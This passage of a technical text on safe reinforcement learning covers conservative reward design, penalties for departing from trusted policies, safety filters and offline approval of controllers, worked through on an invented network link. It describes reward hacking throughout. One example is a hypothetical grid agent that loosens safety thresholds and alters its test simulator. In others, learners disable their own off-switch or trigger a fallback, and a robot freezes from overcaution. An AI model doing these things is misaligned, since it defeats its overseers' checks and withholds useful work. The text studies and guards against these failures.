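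One of Zhang and Guo's findings applies to safeguards that tighten the rules. They lowered the limit from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps. When they imposed the limit of 25 from the start on one of the harder tasks, rewards were much lower and more variable, because a controller can settle into a safe region before it has learned the job. Starting with a looser limit on live equipment allows more harm for a time, which is another reason to begin in a simulator.

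### When the cost is uncertain

Engineers may be able to name a range for the cost but not a single figure. A worst-case objective selects the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function in a set 𝓡:

max over π of [ min over R in 𝓡 of J(π, R) ]

If the set covers overload penalties from 500 to 5,000, the worst case is always 5,000, and the controller chooses normal loading. If somebody extends the range to 20,000 as a precaution, the controller chooses cautious loading. On this link, the method amounts to using a fixed penalty at the top of the range, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the penalty.

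A tail-risk objective leaves the price alone and looks at bad luck. The standard measure is conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(π) = E[ G | G is among the worst α of outcomes ]

G is the total reward over some period, and the choice of period can change which loading the controller chooses. Suppose the period is one minute on the link and each overload carries a penalty of 2,000. In the worst 1 per cent of minutes, every minute under aggressive loading contains an overload, as does one in ten under normal loading. The average rewards are −1,905 for aggressive, −115 for normal and 70 for cautious loading, so the controller chooses cautious loading. If the period is a day, the effect of chance partly evens out over 1,440 minutes. The averages per minute in the worst 1 per cent of days are then about 60, 77 and 70, so the controller chooses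 normal loading. The measure protects an operator who can absorb the average loss but not a terrible day. It needs a good estimate of rare outcomes, which have the least data.

Sometimes no formula for the reward exists, and engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an outcome. They can then train several and use the lowest score, or subtract a charge for disagreement:

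R_low(s, a) = minᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)

R_var(s, a) = mean of the Rᵢ(s, a) − λ · variance of the Rᵢ(s, a)

Both formulas are meant to stop a controller from exploiting a mistake that only some of the models make. Suppose five reward models for the link penalize an overload by 400, 500, 700, 1,300 and 2,500 points. The mean penalty is 1,080, which is just too low to stop aggressive loading. Taking the lowest score applies the 2,500-point penalty and produces normal loading. In the variance formula, λ needs to be chosen carefully because variance is in squared units. A λ of 0.5 would add about 300,000 points to the penalty here and make the controller cautious.

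In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both formulas on a language model and found that λ worked best at that value. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained groups of five smaller ones on its preferences. In some tests they made a quarter of those preferences wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. Using the groups to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the true score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when the wrong preferences were included. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative formulas reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

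*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), published two months later, found that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members make some of the same mistakes. Groups whose members differed from the first stage of training onward did better than groups whose members differed only in the last stage, the kind Coste and colleagues used. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) repeats the warning that some failures are common to every member. On the link, five models trained on records that all give an overload a penalty of 500 would all estimate about 500, so the lowest score would still favour aggressive loading.

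### A penalty for departing from a trusted policy

All the formulas so far require someone to know what kind of harm to look for. Engineers who lack that knowledge may still have a policy π₀ that has behaved acceptably, and they can charge the controller for moving away from it. One version compares the two policies' choices in each state:

J(π, R) − λ · E[ D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the new policy's probability of picking that action divided by the trusted policy's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy picks each action. On the link, which has only one state, the best policy under this formula picks each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/λ). Suppose the trusted policy uses normal loading 98 per cent of the time and each alternative 1 per cent, and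 the overload penalty is still the faulty 500. The controller then uses aggressive loading 71 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 14 per cent when λ is 2, and 3 per cent when λ is 5, so a large enough λ keeps it mostly safe even with the faulty penalty.

The same penalty would limit a real improvement just as much. If aggressive loading really were worth 5.5 points more than normal loading, a controller with a λ of 5 would still choose it only 3 per cent of the time. The divergence becomes infinite if the controller ever takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, so it could not adopt a new setting, however good.

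Comparing actions can also miss slow harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin controller with a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each dose hardly changes the distribution of actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

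J(π, R) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀), where χ² = E[ μ_π(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

μ_π and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies, and the average runs over the new policy's states and actions. This divergence rises much faster than the KL version when the controller enters unfamiliar territory. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the approach gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. The bound depends on r, the correlation between the faulty and true rewards under the trusted policy. They recommend λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the faulty reward under that policy.

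They tested the penalties in settings where the reward had a known fault. In the traffic simulation, the faulty reward was average speed, and a controller without any penalty learned to block a motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato-watering gridworld |
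|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Faulty reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the disaster. Only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the trusted policy in all four settings, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved little of the gain that a correct reward would have produced. These results use whichever of the tested λ values gave the highest true reward, which an operator with a faulty reward cannot measure.

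Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise that way of choosing and combine the idea with a worst-case objective. Their controller prepares for the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the faulty one. After rescaling the faulty reward R to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, they reduce the problem to:

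maximise r · E[R] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀) − E[R]² )

If r is 0.9, the reward has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty a weight of 0.44. If r is 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and 0.95, and the controller stays close to the trusted policy. Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' across several simulations. In a language-model test, it also had a better worst case than a group of reward models used alone. But an engineer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues warn that too broad a set of possible rewards makes the policy overly cautious. They address this by considering only weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. That version lost some of its advantage when they tested it on features missing from its training.

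Sometimes no value of λ works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a frozen safe policy and a reward-hacking one. In two of the four gridworlds, no such weight existed in any of ten runs when the penalty used KL divergence, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement. One of those two was a tomato-watering task like the one in which Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded, so the result probably depends on details such as the trusted policy and the measure of distance.

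### A penalty for side effects

A controller can also do lasting damage to things its reward function does not mention. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose to penalise actions that greatly change what the controller could achieve afterwards, a method they call attainable utility preservation. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the controller learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total auxiliary reward it could go on to earn after taking action a in state s. The new reward is:

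R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes how well the controller could pursue any goal involving the vase, so the reward function penalizes the action even though nobody listed vases as something to protect.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid, using 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner where it got stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full method, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, avoided all the side effects. A version without that model still disabled the off-switch. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour in the crate world.

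Small changes to the formula created new faults. When it compared each action with the starting state instead of with doing nothing, the controller interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When it compared each action with a history in which the controller had never acted, the controller rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. When the formula penalised only losses of ability, the controller disabled its off-switch, because staying on increases what it can do.

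The method would not help on the invented link. No load level affects what the controller can do a minute later, so the penalty would be zero and the controller would remain aggressive. If an overload could burn out the link, the penalty would apply. The method is suited to preventing irreversible damage, and it needs a meaningful "do nothing" action and enough experience to learn every auxiliary value.

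### Limiting what the controller can achieve

A penalty for departing from a trusted policy corrects the reward, and also limits how effectively the controller can pursue any reward, good or bad. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes needs such a limit. An untrained system is rarely competent enough to cause a catastrophe, but a very capable one can reach extreme outcomes that score well under a slightly wrong reward, and most extreme outcomes are bad.

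One paper proves, under its assumptions, that writing a safe reward function takes a prohibitive amount of information. The designer must identify a safe outcome and a long list of alternatives in case that outcome is unattainable. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but could not list every trick in advance.

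A second theorem supports moderate optimisation. However little information the reward contains, some combination of reward function and limit on optimisation does better than an uninformed policy. The limit is a KL penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour, and stopping the learning early has a similar effect. The theorem does not show how to find a limit that works, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also caps the value the system can produce.

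How well this argument applies to a network controller depends on what the controller can change. The proof of the first theorem treats the values of different outcomes, or at least of different groups of outcomes, as independent, but engineers can often judge a new outcome by its resemblance to old ones. If the controller only chooses among three load levels, they can check every choice, as in the penalty table above. The argument is stronger for a controller that can also change routes, thresholds or its own test software. There, removing the ability to edit alarm thresholds may help more than adding another term to the reward.

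### Too much caution

In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a conservative reward stopped useful work altogether when λ was above 1. The controller avoided side effects but never reached the goal. Reaching it would have ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty fraction would have been 1 and the net reward, 1 − λ, would have been negative.

Too much caution can leave a robot unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A robot in a dense crowd predicts where each person might walk and rejects any path that could come too close. As the predictions spread out, they cover every path, and the robot stops. A stationary robot can block an exit, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be more dangerous than one that keeps moving.

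Doing less can also harm people directly. The insulin controller in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation caused harm by giving too little insulin. Attainable utility preservation assigns zero penalty to doing nothing, by design, which is reasonable for a robot near a vase but dangerous for a medical pump. Engineers who write a conservative reward should therefore penalize harm from inaction too. On the link, the reward should count the calls turned away because of cautious loading and penalize lost emergency calls more heavily.

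A more conservative setting does not always reduce reward hacking, either. Many methods are based on the assumption that a policy kept closer to its starting point will behave more safely when it resumes learning in service. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in language models trained for reasoning, more conservative initial training made reward hacking worse during later learning, when the models encountered unfamiliar inputs. This result comes from a single domain very different from network control, but it is a reason to test a stricter setting before relying on it.

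One way to find a workable level is to start with too much caution and relax it, as Turner and colleagues suggest for λ. On the link, an engineer could start with an overload penalty of 20,000 and lower it in steps, retraining the controller in a simulator each time. The controller would begin loading the link normally just below 15,000, before the engineer had tried any penalty low enough to cause aggressive loading. The engineer should then keep lowering the penalty towards the best estimate of the true cost, because at 14,900 the controller would return to cautious loading in the first warm spell.

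The safeguard also needs a trigger for excessive caution. Its overload count cannot detect this problem, because cautious loading produces no overloads. A check on traffic carried would work much faster than the overload test, since the fall from 85 points to 70 is visible in the first minute.

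## Changing the reward while the controller is learning

Suppose the engineers raise the overload penalty for the invented link from 500 points to the correct 2,000. This edit is quick, but the controller will keep loading the link aggressively for some time. Unless the engineers also correct what it has already learned, it can unlearn this behavior only by causing more overloads.

### Why the old behaviour persists

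The reward function affects only policy updates, so right after the change the controller still has the policy that scored best with a penalty of 500.

The updates also start from outdated value estimates. On the link these are 90, 84.5 and 70 points a minute, which still puts aggressive loading first. The error grows when the estimates include future rewards. If the controller shrinks later rewards by 1 per cent a minute, it values its present course at 90 / 0.01 = 9,000 points, whereas the best policy under the new reward is worth 83 / 0.01 = 8,300. Q-learning, a common method, moves each estimate towards a target:

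r + γ · (highest estimate in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the shrinking factor, 0.99. Even when r is correct, the first target for normal loading is 83 + 0.99 × 9,000 = 8,993. A full round of updates therefore removes only 1 per cent of the 700-point error.

On the link, one full round of updates is still enough to put the three loads in the right order, because the choice of load doesn't affect what happens afterwards. Partial updates are riskier because the controller seldom tries cautious loading, so its estimate for that load may stay near the old level of 8,980 while the other two fall towards 8,300. The controller would then switch to cautious loading until new experience corrected that estimate too.

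Stored experience slows the change further. Suppose the replay buffer holds the latest 10,000 minutes, nearly all of them aggressive. Under the new reward, fresh records of aggressive loading average 75 points, but the old ones still average 90. Aggressive loading keeps the higher average until about 41 per cent of the buffer is new, which takes nearly three days and allows about 40 more overloads. Some learners replay surprising records, such as overloads, more often. But as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this changes only how often the learner sees a record, not its content. The learner would replay the stored overloads more often, but still with the old penalty.

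Some controllers learn only from fresh experience and keep no buffer. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that change the reward during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that these controllers avoid outdated records but still have to fit their value estimates to targets that shift as the reward changes.

### A procedure for the change

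These causes suggest an order of work:

1. Suspend the risky actions and pause learning. The safeguard blocks aggressive loading, and engineers save a checkpoint in case the change goes wrong.
2. Rescore the stored experience. Each record of an overload loses a further 1,500 points, and the other records stay as they are.
3. Refit the value function to the rescored records, or reset it and train it afresh.
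4. Let the policy learn from the new values in small steps.
5. Test the new policy away from the live link.
6. Lift the block, and leave the trigger switched on.

This order rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the ways of handling stored rewards after a change.

Rescoring matters most, because the block stops new evidence about aggressive loading from coming in. The 10,000 stored minutes contain about 100 overloads. Rescoring them immediately lowers the average for aggressive loading from 90 to 75, give or take 2 points, which is clearly below the 83 for normal loading. With only 500 stored minutes and five overloads, the margin of error would be about 9 points, too wide to tell whether aggressive loading scores lower than normal loading.

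Rescoring is easiest if the log stores outcomes separately from scores. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the raw reward and raw cost of each step and applies the current penalty weight only when the learner uses the record. *LaRes*, which uses language models to write and revise reward functions during training, stores a score from every reward function with each record and rescores the records whenever a function changes.

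The alternative is to empty the buffer. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the reward only at fixed points, emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, and keeping the reward frozen in between. This suits a reward that changes repeatedly. On the link, emptying the buffer would discard the 100 overloads, which are the best evidence against aggressive loading. Engineers should also check where else the old reward persists. Many learners compute their targets from an older copy of the value function, and some sum rewards over several steps that may span the change. Others rescale rewards automatically, which can alter the weight of a new penalty relative to everything else.

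Refitting the value function keeps what is still useful in it, but the old errors fade slowly. A reset removes them at once but also erases everything else the network has learned, so the policy has to stay frozen until the network is retrained. *ARS* (2025) combines reward rescaling with periodic network resets in learners that handle several tasks. It tests this on a benchmark, where a poor policy just after a reset harms nobody.

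Small policy steps matter because the policy and the value function depend on each other. Each value target depends on the action the policy would take next, so updating the policy can shift the targets before the value function has settled. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises updates in proportion to the typical size of that shift. *LaRes* limits changes to the policy's parameters to keep performance from collapsing when the reward changes.

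Like the trigger, the test should use measures that do not come from the reward, such as overloads and traffic carried in a simulator.

### Harm that nobody logged

Rescoring works on the link because the log records overloads. A log of only total scores would also be enough, because an aggressive minute with an overload scores 95 − 500 = −405 points and nothing else on this link produces that total. If a hardware fault also subtracted 500 points, engineers could not tell from the totals which records to change.

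Suppose the new reward penalises delayed emergency calls, which the old log doesn't include. Engineers can't work out the delays from that log, but they might find them in another system's log and match the times. Otherwise, they could train a model to estimate the missing scores, but Bahrpeyma warns that the learner's score may then rise because the model is wrong about unfamiliar cases. Engineers can't tell such an error from a real improvement without new experience.

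It is safer to start counting delayed calls, set aside the old records for this purpose, and keep the link on cautious loading or under close supervision while new data come in. Rescoring also can't give the controller experience of actions it never took. Both problems are reasons to log more than the present reward needs. Ten extra measurements a minute add only 14,400 numbers a day.

### Successor features

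Engineers who expect to change the reward can build a controller that forecasts outcomes separately from the scores attached to them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of measured features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

For each state and action, the controller learns *successor features*, written ψ(s, a). These forecast the total of each feature, with later amounts shrunk as usual, if the controller takes that action and then keeps to its present policy. Multiplying the forecasts by the weights gives the value:

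Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the reward changes, engineers replace the weights w and keep the forecasts ψ. On the link, the features are the points earned by carrying traffic and the number of overloads, and their original weights are 1 and −500. One minute has no effect on the next, so the forecasts only need to be one-minute averages. Changing the overload weight to −2,000 immediately changes the value of aggressive loading to 95 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 75. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning the forecasts takes no reward signal, so they were right even while the penalty was wrong.

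The method fails if the new penalty is for something the controller never learned to forecast. Suppose aggressive, normal and cautious loading delay 0.03, 0.02 and 0.001 emergency calls a minute, and the operator now wants to deduct 1,000 points for each delayed call. Cautious loading becomes the best choice, but ψ has no entry for delayed calls. Engineers could still look for the weights on the two existing features that best reproduce the new average rewards.

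| Loading | Forecast points, overloads | Value, penalty 500 | Value, penalty 2,000 | True value with delays penalised | Best fit from two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 95, 0.01 | 90 | 75 | 45 | 44 |
| Normal | 85, 0.001 | 84.5 | 83 | 63 | 70 |
| Cautious | 70, 0 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 61 |

Under the fit, carrying traffic counts as nearly always good, so normal loading ranks first and loses 6 points a minute. Fitting weights this way also requires records scored with the new reward, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and those records are missing if nobody logged the harm. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that a version of the method finds a near-optimal policy for a new reward if that reward is a weighted sum of the learned features.

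A subtler limit is that the forecasts assume the controller keeps its old policy. New weights therefore give the value of the old policy under the new reward, and once the policy changes, the controller has to relearn the forecasts. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed both the benefit and the limit on a ten-by-ten grid. When the goal moved to another corner every 100 episodes, a learner with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar learner without them. But the successor-feature learner went back to mostly random moves after every change. When the researchers fixed the share of random moves at 30 per cent, it learned the first goal but kept hitting the 200-step time limit after the goal moved. Operators want to avoid a burst of random actions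 just after a failure, so this relearning belongs in a simulator.

Storing several policies helps, because the controller can then choose among them. Barreto and colleagues compute the value of each stored policy's actions under the new weights and, in every state, take the action with the highest value. They prove that the combined policy does at least as well as each stored one, apart from estimation errors. In their test, a simulated agent collected objects in four rooms, and the objects' values changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such changes, their method earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies more crudely, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

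They also prove a limit on how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, so it is too loose to be useful for a large change of penalty. On the link, with γ at 0.99 and features scaled to about 1, it allows a shortfall of 300,000 points, while the total value at stake is 8,300.

### A safeguard that changes the reward when it takes over

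A safeguard can also change the reward each time it intervenes. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), using a simulated load balancer, the kind of task that Hamadanian and colleagues later used to study drift. The controller assigns each request to one of ten servers of different speeds and chooses how long to wait, from 5 to 50 milliseconds, before sending a duplicate to another server.

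The safeguard takes over when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. Its fallback policy sends each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until every queue is empty. Meanwhile, the controller's objective gains a second term:

minimise Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Mᵢ + β · Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Fᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time of decision i and Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, so the first sum is the total time requests spend waiting. Fᵢ is 1 while the fallback is running and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set β to 500, which makes each moment under the fallback count as much as 500 extra waiting requests.

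Without that term, the controller would learn to trigger the fallback. A new controller acts almost at random and performs worse than the fallback. Suppose it leaves an average of 400 requests waiting, whereas the fallback leaves 100. Any action that fills a queue quickly then improves the score, because the fallback takes over sooner. Ordinary trial and error reinforces those actions, even if the controller does not plan around the switch, and the controller never gets the practice that might have brought its own average down to 80. With β at 500, time under the fallback counts as 600 (100 + 500), so the controller scores better by staying in charge and improving.

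Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning. They raised the share of small requests, then doubled the request rate, then shuffled the servers' speeds. Each change made the controller's policy unsuitable and pushed a queue past 100. The fallback kept the longest queue below 300 and the response time below 100 milliseconds, and the controller gradually learned a new policy. In two of the workloads, the controller reduced both the average and the 90th-percentile response time by 9.8 and 11.5 per cent compared with the best of the fallback and several fixed rules. A controller without the safeguard failed within the first 1 per cent of the experiment because its queues grew without limit.

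Early in training, the protected controller occasionally exceeded the 100-millisecond limit. The fallback can drain the queues only while total demand is below the servers' total capacity. The learning method also had to discard everything that happened under the fallback, which wastes data just when conditions have changed.

The main obstacle to copying the design may be that some controllers make decisions too slowly. After repeated violations, the safeguard made the controller explore more, then reduced the exploration so gradually that the maximum setting took 100,000 decisions to wear off. A busy load balancer makes that many decisions quickly, but the invented link, which makes one a minute, would need 69 days.

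### When a restriction costs nothing

Mao and colleagues also prove that a restriction need not reduce the best achievable performance. They take a set of forbidden states, B, and change the problem so that a controller entering B stays there for ever with a reward of minus infinity. If the best policy in the original problem never enters B, it remains the best in the changed one, because the change does not affect policies that avoid B and cannot raise the value of any other.

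*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions much as a shield does. The ideal filter intervenes only when an action might take the system outside the largest set of states from which the controller can certainly avoid failure. With this filter, learning is safe throughout, and any learning method that normally converges still does. The learned policy, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy.

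In their theorem, Mao and colleagues compare the restricted controller with the best policy of any kind, which they assume is safe. Oh and colleagues' theorem compares it only with the best policy that never fails, so an operator may still give up a lot by ruling out a small risk.

Both need some way to avoid the forbidden states with certainty, and random events can make that impossible. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, simulated requests arrive at random, so there is always a tiny chance that 991 arrive before any server finishes one. The ten queues can hold only 990 requests with each queue below 100, so no policy could then keep them all below 100. Strictly, the theorem's condition therefore fails in their experiment. Their system also differs from the theorem because its penalty is finite and the controller regains control once the queues are empty.

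If engineers forbid aggressive loading on the link, the operator loses nothing, because the best policy under the corrected reward never uses it. If they forbid overloads altogether, only cautious loading remains, and the operator loses 13 points a minute compared with normal loading. Oh and colleagues' theorem still holds in this second case, since cautious loading is the best policy that never causes an overload.

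For restrictions that the best policy would sometimes run into, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a limit on the loss. Their safeguard hands control to a backup policy when an action looks too dangerous, and rewrites the stored record so that the controller learns from a penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most:

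2P / (1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the safeguard would override the best policy at some point, and ε allows for imperfect learning. The largest possible total reward is 1 / (1 − γ), so if P is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 2 per cent of that maximum, plus ε. If P is one half or more, the limit is useless because it allows the entire reward to be lost.

The theorems also assume that the environment and the reward stay the same. If either changes, engineers have to check again which policy is best and whether the restriction blocks it. Under the old penalty of 500, blocking aggressive loading appears to lose the operator 5.5 points a minute, when it actually gains 8.

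Filters are also imperfect in practice. Calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous measurements, and Oh and colleagues' simulated car had more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. A version that relied directly on the network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Another version simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still reach a safe state. It had no violations in five runs of each of two tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. That check works because a stationary car is safe in those tasks. Many networks that carry traffic have no comparable safe state, because stopping the traffic is itself a failure.

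### A reward with two modes

Engineers can avoid most of the work of changing a reward by building the switch in before learning starts. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this for a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. The reward depends on whether the aircraft is inside a "safety box", which means within 8,000 metres of an altitude of 35,000 metres, within 800 metres per second of a speed of 2,500 metres per second, and within 5 degrees of level flight.

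Inside the box, the reward penalises small departures from the target altitude, speed and angle. Outside it, the aim becomes recovery. The formula uses a distance d from the centre of the box, which equals 1 at the edge if only one measurement is off target:

R_outside = −50 − 25·d + 150·(reduction in d) − 10 if d increases

Both formulas also penalize control effort and abrupt changes. The aircraft loses about 2.6 points a step for its position at the edge of the altitude range, but at least 75 just outside it, before any bonus for moving back.

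The controller chooses among 20 combinations of nose angle and throttle. A separate shield, the same in both modes, enforces physical limits such as maximum heating, so the penalties only have to guide recovery. In Rastgoftar's simulated flight, the aircraft starts at too steep an angle, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a physical limit. Rastgoftar does not compare this controller with one that uses a single formula throughout, so the flight does not show how much the second formula helps.

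A bonus for recovery could reward the controller for leaving the box and coming back, which is the same fault that Mao and colleagues had to prevent. Here that can happen only if the aircraft can reduce d by more than 0.5 in one step, for example by turning more than 2.5 degrees. Designers of any two-mode reward should check that a round trip always loses points.

Because the mode depends only on the aircraft's current state, the reward function never changes. The scores in stored records stay correct, and the value function learns both modes from the start, so engineers don't have to rescore the records or refit the value function. But the switch responds only to conditions that the designers foresaw and the controller can measure. No reading on the invented link would have shown that the overload penalty was 500 points instead of 2,000, so engineers would still have had to correct it by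 hand.

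## Approving models in advance and reverting to them

While engineers work out a better reward, the safeguard can *prune* the controller's models so the controller uses only the *approved set* of models tested beforehand. Engineers need to decide in advance on the criteria for approving a model and what to do when no approved model suits current conditions.

### Testing a model on the link

The most direct test is to run the model and count overloads. Suppose engineers want 95 per cent confidence that a model using normal loading causes fewer than 0.005 overloads a minute. At that rate, the model would be worth 85 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 75 points a minute, the same as aggressive loading, so a model with a lower rate is better than the faulty one it may replace.

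A model with an overload rate of 0.005 per minute has probability 0.995ⁿ of running for n minutes without an overload. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 598, so just under ten hours without an overload is enough to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. However, a sound model with a rate of 0.001 has only a 55 per cent chance of passing this test (0.999⁵⁹⁸), so the test rejects nearly half of the good candidates. A longer trial that allows one or two overloads can give the same confidence while rejecting fewer of them.

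| Overloads allowed | Length of trial | Chance that a model with a rate of 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 minutes (10 hours) | 55% |
| 1 | 947 minutes (16 hours) | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 minutes (21 hours) | 87% |

Engineers must choose the row before the trial starts. If they repeat the ten-hour test until the model passes, a model with a rate of 0.005 has a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts.

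The confidence figure holds only for conditions like those in the trial. Ten quiet hours overnight provide little evidence of how the model will perform at the evening peak, and if overloads come in clusters, 598 minutes provide less evidence than the formula implies. A model that always loads the link cautiously would pass every time, so approval should also require a minimum amount of traffic carried.

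### Approval from recorded data

A live trial exposes customers to an unproven model. Engineers can sometimes avoid one by estimating from existing records how the candidate would have done, a method called off-policy evaluation. The usual technique, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded reward by

π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The weight on each recorded action is the candidate's probability of taking that action, divided by the probability under the old policy, which was running at the time. If the old policy used normal loading in 1 per cent of minutes and the candidate always uses it, each recorded minute of normal loading counts 100 times and all other minutes have a weight of zero.

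A high estimate isn't enough for approval, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explains, because it may be high by luck. Engineers need a lower bound that is correct with a chosen level of confidence. Thomas and colleagues proposed several in 2015, and *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses one that relies on the empirical Bernstein inequality:

lower bound = average − √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

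The average is over the n weighted rewards, V is their variance, b is the width of their possible range, and δ is the accepted chance of error.

Suppose engineers score the link's records with the correct penalty of 2,000 and approve normal loading once its lower bound exceeds 75. If the old policy always used normal loading, they typically need about 3,400 minutes of records, or a little over two days. This is longer than the ten-hour trial because the formula allows for any pattern of rewards, while the trial's length is based on knowing that only overloads matter. If the records come from the faulty controller, which tries normal loading in 1 per cent of minutes, they need about 450,000 minutes, or ten months. The operator therefore can't rely on the faulty controller's log to approve a replacement, and should build up the evidence while the system is healthy.

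The bound is also useful only if the reward is well chosen. With the old penalty of 500 and enough records, the same procedure would approve aggressive loading.

### Improving on a baseline

An operator that already has an acceptable model may only want assurance that a new one is no worse. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines this aim, *safe policy improvement*, for a new policy learned from the old policy's records. With high probability, the new policy must perform better than the old one or fall short of it by no more than an agreed amount.

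*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes an approach from Thomas and colleagues in which engineers train a new policy on part of the records and mix it with the old one in steps of 10 per cent. They evaluate every mixture on the remaining records and keep the one with the highest lower bound. Each extra candidate adds another chance of a lucky result. With ten candidates and a chance of error (δ) of 5 per cent for each, the overall chance of error could approach 50 per cent, so engineers should use a δ of 0.5 per cent instead.

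The paper's own method, SPIBB, changes the old policy only where there are enough records. Suppose it requires 1,000 recorded minutes at a load level. If aggressive loading happened to go well for 100 minutes, SPIBB would still use it only as often as the old policy did, because there is too little data to justify a switch. But SPIBB doesn't correct the reward, so after 1,000 recorded minutes it would let the controller switch to aggressive loading.

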